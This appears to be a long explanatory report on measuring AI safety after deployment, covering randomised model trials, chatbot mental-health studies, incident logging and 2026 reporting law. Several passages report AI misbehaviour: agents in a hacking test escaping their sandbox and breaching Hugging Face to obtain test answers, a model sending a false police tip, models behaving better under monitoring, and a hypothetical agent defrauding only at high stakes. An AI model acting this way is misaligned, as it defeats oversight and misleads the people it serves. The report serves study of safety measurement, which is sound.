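Suppose an operator puts 1% of its users into a lottery for a month. Half of them get Model A, half get Model B, and everyone else follows the normal routing rules. The two groups will have the same mix of settings apart from chance, including the features that nobody recorded. The difference in incidents per user then estimates the average effect of assigning Model A instead of Model B. It includes what replay leaves out, such as later turns, actions on real files, and changes in what people ask. (If the odds vary between requests, the analyst also needs the logged probabilities.)

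The result applies to the kinds of users and conversations that were in the lottery. If the operator exempts high-risk conversations, the lottery provides no evidence about them. The result also does not predict either model's crude rate after normal routing resumes, because deployment selection will then affect the rate again.

The operator should randomise by message, conversation or user, depending on how quickly the harm develops. Randomising each message is enough to compare single replies, but measuring harms that develop during a conversation requires using one model throughout. Measuring slower harms, such as growing dependence, requires keeping each user on the same model for weeks, as in trials of whether chatbots affect loneliness.

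As in the coding-agent trial, the analyst should count every incident under the assigned model, even if the user switched models or a fallback model answered. Random assignment can also serve as an instrumental variable for estimating the effect of actually using Model A, unless users see the model's name and behave differently because of it.

Dividing incidents by the number of messages can hide an effect, because the model may influence how much people use it. Suppose the lottery assigns 100,000 users to each model, and both models cause 5 incidents per 100,000 messages. If Model A's users send 20 messages each and Model B's send 10, there will be 100 incidents with Model A and 50 with Model B. Being assigned to Model A rather than Model B doubles a user's risk, even though the rate per message is the same.

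### How many responses a trial needs

Rare harms require very large trials. With two groups of equal size, the number of responses needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Williams and colleagues found unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. To detect a new model that halves this rate to 1.85, a trial would need

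n = 7.84 × 0.0000555 / 0.0000185² ≈ 1,270,000

responses from each model. A lottery covering 1% of traffic would reach that number after the product had produced about 250 million responses. The true requirement is higher, because responses to the same user resemble each other and therefore carry less information than responses to different users.

The trial would record about 47 unsafe responses from the old model and 24 from the new one. Detecting that the rate has halved takes about 71 incidents in total, however rare the harm is, so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many responses. For a failure that occurs once in ten million responses, each model would have to produce about 470 million. Replay needs similarly large samples, but no user sees the responses.

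### Withholding a safer model

In that trial, participants would receive about 24 more unsafe responses about self-harm than if they had all used the new model. Medical researchers generally consider random assignment acceptable only when experts are genuinely unsure which treatment is better. But OpenAI's clinicians had already found the updated GPT-5 better than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, so it would be hard to defend randomly giving people in distress the older model just to measure the difference more precisely.

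Never randomising also carries a risk. If an operator sends every conversation involving distress to the worse model because it wrongly believes that model is better, its logs will contain no comparison that could reveal the mistake. Doctors were similarly confident in hormone therapy until a randomised trial contradicted them.

Operators can reduce the ethical problem of random assignment by replaying conversations first and dropping any model that does clearly worse. They can also randomise only borderline requests, where they have no strong reason to prefer either model. When a company doesn't have enough computing power to give everyone a new model at once, it can draw lots for who gets it first, so that the study itself doesn't delay the rollout. Someone outside the product team can check the results at planned intervals and stop the trial early if one model is clearly causing more harm.

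## Do chatbots harm vulnerable people or attract them?

People who use chatbots heavily tend to be more distressed than people who don't, and researchers disagree about why. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Among those who used AI every day, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other background characteristics, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of such symptoms (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

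Chatbot use and distress could be linked in three ways. Chatbots may worsen people's mental health, for example by agreeing with a delusion or taking up time that users would have spent with friends. Distressed people may seek out chatbots. Or a third factor, such as divorce or job loss, may cause both. Perlis and colleagues consider their results equally consistent with all three.

A hidden factor would not have to be strong to explain the gap between 32.0 and 25.9. The ratio is 1.24, which has an E-value of 1.8. A history of depression could explain the gap if it were 1.8 times as common among daily users and made current symptoms 1.8 times as likely.

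If distress leads people to chatbots, the association between chatbot use and distress is due to reverse causation, in which the supposed effect brings about the supposed cause. For example, people may take antacids for the early pain of an undiagnosed stomach cancer, which makes antacids appear to cause cancer. Similarly, someone in the first days of a manic episode may talk to a chatbot all night. If a doctor diagnoses mania a month later, the records will show heavy chatbot use followed by mania, even though the mania began first. Researchers need to know when symptoms first appeared, not just when they were diagnosed.

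More than one explanation can apply to the same person. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s and attributes his manic episode to drugs. His chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so it may have worsened an illness that it did not start.

### Why prevalence figures cannot show harm

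In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, that is about 150,000, 70,000 and 150,000 people respectively. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the estimates.

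These figures are useful for deciding how much help to provide, but they do not show whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. Some people in any large population have suicidal plans or psychosis. To measure harm, researchers would need to know how many of the same users would have had these problems without ChatGPT.

Comparing users with non-users would not be enough to show that chatbots cause harm. Suppose that 2,000 people in a city of 1,000,000 have suicidal plans in a given week, and that a chatbot has no effect on any of them. If 30% of those 2,000 people use the chatbot, and 10% of everyone else does, then 0.60% of users will have suicidal plans, almost four times the rate among non-users (0.16%).

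The chatbot could even be helping. If it led 100 of its 600 suicidal users to abandon their plans, the share among users would still be 0.50%, about three times the share among non-users. Confounding by indication can make a useful blood-pressure drug look harmful in the same way.

### A platform study and a randomised trial

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies, one of ordinary ChatGPT use and one a randomised trial. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. It compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. It also collected 4,076 survey responses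 and followed about 6,000 power users for three months.

Most power users rarely or never showed a given emotional cue, but a small group showed such cues in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months, the frequency of these cues mostly stayed level or fell, but it rose for a minority of users. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in users' lives had caused the increases.

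*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed the study.

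Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28. The researchers did not assign these amounts, so only the comparisons between modes and between kinds of conversation are randomized.

| Finding | Ordinary use | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional cues in voice and text | Most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice | No clear increase with voice |
| Heavy and light users | Power users showed more emotional cues | Heavier users showed more cues and had worse outcomes |
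| Who decided the mode | The user | Chance |
| Who decided the amount of use | The user | The user, above a daily minimum |

The studies disagree about voice, which the trial assigned at random but ordinary users choose for themselves. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional contact choose voice, which would explain why emotional cues are so common in ordinary voice conversations. The disagreement is good evidence of selection, although the trial also differed from ordinary use because most participants had to discuss set topics and the researchers had given the voices special personalities. The studies agree about heavy use, but neither randomised it, so both could have the same bias.

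The trial's headline result changed between versions. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. But the assigned mode affected that time, with text users averaging 4.4 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.2. Six minutes a day was therefore typical for someone using the engaging voice but unusually keen for someone using text. If keen users are lonelier, comparing people who spent the same time would make text look worse than it is.

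In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of mode or conversation type. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The trial gives some evidence about the direction of this link. Participants who were less sociable at the start later used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), as expected if selection explains the link. But Phang and colleagues found that less sociable participants also became slightly more sociable during the month (−0.07), perhaps only because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average. If initial sociability were the only link between heavy use and later changes in sociability, heavy users should have become very slightly more sociable, but they became less sociable (−0.22).

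Initial sociability therefore cannot explain the decline, but something that happened during the month could. For example, a participant who fell ill in the second week might have seen fewer friends and talked to the chatbot more. Differences in chatbot use also account for only about 5% of the variation in how much people's social lives changed.

The trial cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one. On average, participants became less lonely and less sociable, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused these changes. The trial was also far too small to measure the rarest and most serious harms. If its participants resembled ChatGPT's users, only one or two of the 981 would have shown signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

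### Evidence that distress comes first

Some of the strongest evidence for selection comes from studies that follow people over time. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. In another study, Chinese college students with depression were more likely to use AI for companionship, but not for learning. If AI use in general caused depression, we would expect depression to be linked to both uses. The pattern is consistent with depressed students turning to AI for comfort, but also with harm caused only by using AI for companionship.

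Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to test whether chatbot use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts chatbot use. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more for company, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, however, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness.

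Folk and Dunn conclude that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make the loneliness worse. They urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The broad measure is the more stable of the two, which favours the selection result, but it may also be slow to register recent changes in loneliness.

Early chatbot use can predict later loneliness without causing it if people differ in lasting ways. A shy person, for example, may use a chatbot more and feel lonelier in every survey. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third, but feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety later. The researchers tried a model designed to separate lasting differences between students from changes within each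 student, but it did not produce a usable result, so neither finding is good evidence of cause and effect.

### Evidence that chatbots make distress worse

Researchers who suspect harm often point to displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. Lower in-person contact accounted for much of the link between engagement and well-being.

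This fits displacement, but the second survey measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being at the same time. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year, became unhappy and then turned to a chatbot would give the same answers. Engagement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later engagement.

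The study also lost 63% of its participants. People with higher initial well-being were less likely to return, and so were the most intensive users. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but unmeasured ones could still bias the results.

Whether displacement does harm also depends on what the chatbot replaces. In a preregistered study in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) found that texting a random stranger daily was better for loneliness than daily contact with a chatbot. A chatbot that replaces such human contact could therefore leave people lonelier than they would otherwise be, even if its conversations do no damage. For someone with nobody to text, the relevant comparison is with no conversation at all.

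Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest a more direct mechanism for psychosis, in which chatbots' tendencies to flatter users and invent facts contribute to delusions in people who are already vulnerable. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that many clinicians see a minority of users drift into delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms without establishing that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

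*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. Reviewers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three.

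Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only ordinary chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Reverse causation could produce the same pattern if people who are becoming psychotic for the first time turn to chatbots to make sense of what is happening to them.

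The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the reviewers selected the 28 cases for apparent harm and had no chat logs to check. It probably also missed cases, since a doctor who never asks about chatbots is unlikely to record their use. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users, in May 2024. But those months were more than half of the study period, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing.

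Bergson and colleagues also write that their 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These percentages are not comparable, because the first is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, the second is a share of users in a week, and the third is a share of messages.

The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence that chatbots commonly cause distress in healthy people. Chatbots may still worsen distress in people who are already unwell, and the Vanderbilt cases are a reason to test this.

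### A study that could separate the explanations

The most useful trial would randomise the amount of use among people who already rely on chatbots for company or emotional support. It would be hard to justify asking vulnerable people to use a chatbot more, but researchers could ask a randomly chosen group to use it much less. A third group could cut down and spend the time texting another person, which would test whether it matters that chatbot use replaces contact with people. Because some participants may depend on the chatbot, researchers would need to offer other support and exclude anyone in immediate danger.

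Each week for two months before assignment, participants would report their symptoms, sleep, drug use, social contact and any major events, while logs recorded their chatbot use. After assignment, clinicians would assess participants without knowing which group they were in. Chat logs would be a poor measure of the outcome, because people who talk to a chatbot less also leave fewer signs of distress in the logs.

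*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a randomised trial of companion chatbots with 183 people. A trial of serious harm would have to be much larger. To detect a halving of OpenAI's 0.15% weekly rate of suicidal planning, it would need about 31,000 people in each group. If researchers recruited people at higher risk, 5% of whom would otherwise have a serious episode during the study, they could detect a halving with about 940 in each group.

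| Explanation | Weekly records before assignment | After a random group cuts its use |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot causes distress | Use rises first, then distress | Distress falls |
| Distress leads people to the chatbot | Distress rises first, then use | Distress stays the same, or rises if the chatbot was helping |
| A third factor causes both | Both rise after the same event | Distress stays the same |
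| The chatbot worsens existing distress | Distress rises, then use, then distress rises further | Distress falls mainly among people who were already unwell |

Cutting use could have no effect under either the second or the third explanation, so researchers would need the weekly records as well as the trial to tell the two apart. The records alone aren't enough because the order of events can suggest a cause that isn't there. A bereavement might disturb someone's sleep at once, lead to long nights with a chatbot a week later and bring on depression after a month. Use would rise before depression, as if the chatbot had caused it, but a randomly assigned reduction in use would leave the depression unchanged.

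## What carries over from drug safety to AI, and what does not

Most methods of correcting for deployment selection come from drug research. Their assumptions usually hold for drugs but often fail for AI systems.

### Defining the exposure

A tablet of a given drug and dose contains the same substance in every pharmacy. An AI system, by contrast, combines a model with instructions, tools and safeguards, and its operator can change any of these overnight without telling users. The potential outcome Y(A), what would happen if System A handled a case, is well defined only if "System A" refers to one fixed combination of these parts.

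Suppose an agent causes 10 incidents per 100,000 tasks for eleven weeks, and then an update to one of its tools raises the rate to 100 in the twelfth. If use is the same each week, the average over the twelve weeks is 17.5. That average is correct for the whole period, but anyone deciding whether to use the agent now faces a rate almost six times as high.

An analyst could start a new record each time the system changes, but if it changes weekly, each record would contain very little data. A compromise is to start a new record only for changes that could plausibly affect the incident under study, such as a new permission to delete files. The analyst should decide which changes count before looking at the incidents.

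### Effects that spread between users

A blood-pressure pill rarely affects anyone but the patient who takes it, so most drug studies assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference". It fails for vaccines, which also protect the neighbours of vaccinated people, and it can fail for AI systems because they share users, code and attackers.

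Randomly assigning conversations to models can still produce misleading incident rates when attackers retry. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations and picks Model A or Model B at random for each one. The users include 100 attackers, whom Model A always refuses and Model B always helps. An attacker who gets Model A starts new conversations until Model B answers, so all 100 succeed. Model B's rate is then 100 incidents in about 500,000 conversations, or 20 per 100,000. If Model B handled every conversation, there would still be 100 incidents, but its rate would be 10 per 100,000. The experiment therefore doubles Model B's apparent rate. It also makes it look as if giving half the conversations to Model A prevented harm, although the number of incidents is the same either way.

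Assigning a model to each account would help contain spillover, unless attackers open several accounts. Vaccine researchers sometimes assign whole villages to one treatment, and an AI operator could do the same with whole companies or regions. Assigning whole groups keeps more of the spillover within each group but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. An analyst who counted 1,000 computers infected by such a worm as 1,000 independent incidents would greatly overstate the evidence, because the infections spread from one computer to another.

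### Systems that react to being studied

Patients and doctors may behave differently during a trial, but the chemistry of the drug stays the same. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding certain results, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They also argue that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this problem.

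Adjusting for the user and the task can't correct field data on a model that behaves better when it detects monitoring, because the monitoring changes the model's behaviour. A comparison of two models would still be fair if both reacted to monitoring to the same degree, but analysts have no good reason to assume they do. Investigators should also avoid relying on a model's own account of what it did.

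### Settings open to only one system

Doctors can usually choose between rival drugs, so researchers can find similar patients who took each one. But some AI systems are used in settings where no other system is, so researchers have no similar cases from another system to compare.

A security breach in July 2026 happened in such a setting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested the hacking skills of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test.

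Records of ordinary ChatGPT use could not have provided a comparison, because ordinary users had neither the unreleased model nor a version without those classifiers. To learn whether another model would have done the same, researchers would have to run the same test on it in a more secure environment.

### Where AI is easier to study

In other ways, AI systems are easier to study than drugs. An operator can log every request and reply, whereas insurance records show only that a patient collected a prescription, not whether they took it. An operator can also randomise with a few lines of code, while drug researchers have to recruit each patient for a trial.

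AI incidents can also be repeated. Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction may stop the drug to see whether the reaction goes away, but giving it again as a test can be dangerous. If a coding agent wipes a database, its operator can run the same task 1,000 times on a copy. If Agent A wipes the copy in 30 runs and Agent B in 3, the original incident was unlikely with either agent but ten times as likely with A. Outside researchers seldom have these advantages, because normally only the operator has the logs and the copy.

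Fast data also allow frequent checks, but each check adds a chance of a false alarm. An analyst who tests each week's data separately at the 5% level has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Sequential methods correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each check, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole year at 5%. Gailmard and colleagues cite the US Vaccine Safety Datalink as evidence that this kind of continuous analysis detects problems faster.

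### What a clean record says about catastrophes

Some harms are so severe that a single case would be a disaster, and the field data usually contain none. A clean record still limits how high the rate could be. If each use has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

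(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

Suppose a coding agent has completed 1,000,000 tasks without destroying a customer's database. The upper bound on the rate of destroyed databases is 3 per million tasks. But if the agent could reach a live database in only 2,000 of those tasks, the bound for tasks with that access is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the company allows access to live databases in 100,000 tasks next year and the true rate equals this bound, the expected number of destroyed databases is 150. An analyst who applied the overall bound would expect at most 0.3.

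The 2,000 tasks may also be less informative than they look. If they came from 20 companies, and the agent would either handle all of a company's tasks safely or fail at all of them, then the effective sample size is 20 and the bound is about 14%.

If an agent has never entered a setting, n is zero and any rate is possible there. The Hugging Face breach illustrates this, because millions of harmless public conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol would have put no limit on what agents might do during a hacking test with the classifiers off.

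The bound also does not cover behaviour that changes with the stakes. A purchasing agent might handle 1,000,000 orders below $100 without committing fraud. It may never commit fraud, or it may do so only when it could gain more than $1 million. Both hypotheses predict a perfect record on small orders, so the record is not evidence for one over the other. Someone who gave the second hypothesis a 1% probability before seeing the record should still give it 1% afterwards, and more small orders would not change this. Telling the two apart would require high-stakes tests that the agent takes to be real, or research into how the model makes decisions.

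### Proposals to adapt drug surveillance

According to Balendran, Embi coined the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for the monitoring of healthcare algorithms. It is modelled on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs after approval. However, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

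Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal tests. If M₀ is a tool's performance at the start, M₁ its performance later, and τ the largest acceptable drop, the hospital tests the hypothesis

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

and raises an alarm if the data reject it. Separate tests look for changes in the patients and for changes in how patients' features relate to their illnesses.

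This would only partly help with deployment selection. If doctors begin to use an unchanged tool on harder cases, its accuracy may fall and set off the alarm. The hospital could use the test for a change in patients to identify the likely cause, but it would still need to standardise the results to learn how the tool would have done with its original patients. Dolin and colleagues leave out language models, and they acknowledge that hospitals often get the correct diagnosis late or never, which makes performance hard to measure.

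Gailmard and colleagues propose a reporting system modelled partly on the FDA's. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine nobody had tested for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug, and in 1962 it required them to report adverse reactions. The main attraction of such reports for AI is that they can reveal harms no one thought to test for.

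Incident reports are much less useful for comparing systems. Gailmard and colleagues list the choices that designers of a reporting system must make: which events to report, what information to include, who reports, how quickly, who sees the reports, and what penalties and protections apply. The list doesn't include exposure, meaning how much each system is used, although regulators could require it as part of the information. Without it, nobody can turn the reports into incident rates.

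The purpose of a reporting system also affects what it collects. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible. People who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer a report. A company facing penalties could therefore have fewer reports than a company protected from them, even if both have the same incident rate.

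Wei and Heim suggest collecting reports from several groups. An estimated 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration, partly because at least ten other reporting systems supplement the agency's main one. AI developers may find this reporting rate hard to match. Matias and Zhang point out that a developer that releases a model's weights cannot observe incidents on other people's computers. It also cannot count exposure there.

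### What operators would need to log

The study designs taken from medicine would work much better for AI if operators recorded a few facts at the time of each use.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The requested model, the answering model, and the version of the model, instructions and tools | Defining the exposure and attributing incidents after a fallback |
| The router's score and the probability it gave each model | Weighting by true propensity scores, and comparisons at a threshold |
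| Which safeguards were on, their thresholds, and whether they triggered | Separating the model from the product, and studying changes to safeguards |
| Permissions and human oversight at the start, and each later change | Comparing similar settings and avoiding immortal time |
| All use in each setting, including use without incidents | Setting-specific rates |
| A coded identifier and first-use date for each user or organisation | New-user designs |
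| Separate dates for the incident, its detection and its report | Correcting for delays |

The last row matters because detection can take months. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. An incident count made at the end of August would have missed it.

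An operator can measure exposure without keeping every harmless conversation. It could keep all incidents and a random 1% of the rest, then count each sampled conversation as 100. If the sample contained 1,200 high-risk conversations, the service handled about 120,000 of them, give or take 6%. Epidemiologists use similar sampling in case-control studies. However, if researchers later discover a new kind of harm, the operator will already have deleted most of the conversations that contained it.

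### What the law requires in late 2026

The main rules on monitoring and reporting in Europe and the United States cover different systems and start at different times.

| Rule | What it covers | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Track, document and report serious incidents | In force since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
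| EU Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models that sign it | Report cybersecurity breaches within 5 days and other serious harm within 15 | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | High-risk systems, such as some medical and hiring tools | Monitor performance after release and report serious incidents | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027 |
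| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US federal key practices | Mainly the training and evaluation of capable agents | Prepare for, investigate and report incidents | Voluntary, published in October 2026 |

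Amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect on July 27 this year postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk AI inside certain regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The amendments did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, but those articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates.

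None of these rules specifies how to compare the safety of two systems or requires companies to publish exposure by setting. Article 72 comes closest, because it requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, but it doesn't specify the method of analysis. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't list router probabilities among those events. Technical standards could supply what is missing, but European Parliament Research reports that only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

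The reporting thresholds also leave out many incidents. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have criticised several of these terms as vague.

California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers cases where a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit the deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Even when an incident qualifies, the report must include little more than a date and a short summary.

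The Hugging Face breach tested these definitions. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, while OpenAI notified the European authorities. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that European law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. One reason for doubt is that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the breach was never released (TNW, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

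These thresholds are another form of selection. Two developers whose agents escape equally often could have different official records because one's agents happened to cause more damage, or because one had already released its model. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends extending the rules to near misses and internal use, improving how agents are identified, and specifying which data developers must preserve.

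The federal practices already include near misses. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits or weaken human oversight. Actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions do not count as uninstructed, so a model that attackers can easily hijack might still have few control incidents. The document also has each organisation set its own severity criteria, so companies' counts are hard to compare.

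According to Hoefer, the guidance asks for tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. These help investigators explain a single incident but do not show how often incidents occur. In October the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

### Objections to disclosure

The records needed for fair comparisons would include very private information. A router's score for suicide risk is effectively health data, and a study that follows people from their first use has to link their conversations over time. Operators can reduce the privacy risk by replacing names with codes and by keeping a conversation's category instead of its text, but without the text, researchers couldn't check whether the category was right.

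Another partial solution from medicine is the FDA's Sentinel system, which sends the same analysis to insurers and hospitals to run on their own records and return summaries. AI companies could run shared analyses in the same way. But data holders often withhold very small counts from summaries to protect individuals, and when harms are rare, this could remove data from the high-risk settings that matter most.

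Companies also have commercial reasons to object. Publishing exposure by setting would reveal to competitors who a company's customers are and what they do, and publishing the exact thresholds of safeguards could help attackers get past them. Hoefer adds that a candid report is valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what a company knew and when. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the law firm Latham & Watkins warns that companies may face civil claims from affected users, as well as fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to report.

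Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report voluntarily. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, one of Gailmard and colleagues' examples, shields them from civil liability and from FAA penalties such as losing a flying certificate. GovAI recommends trying similar protections for AI developers.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine their reports and remove identifying details. Others could still learn about new kinds of failure, but nobody could match an incident to a model's exposure if the report did not identify the model. A regulator could collect the model's identity in confidence and leave it out of the published version.
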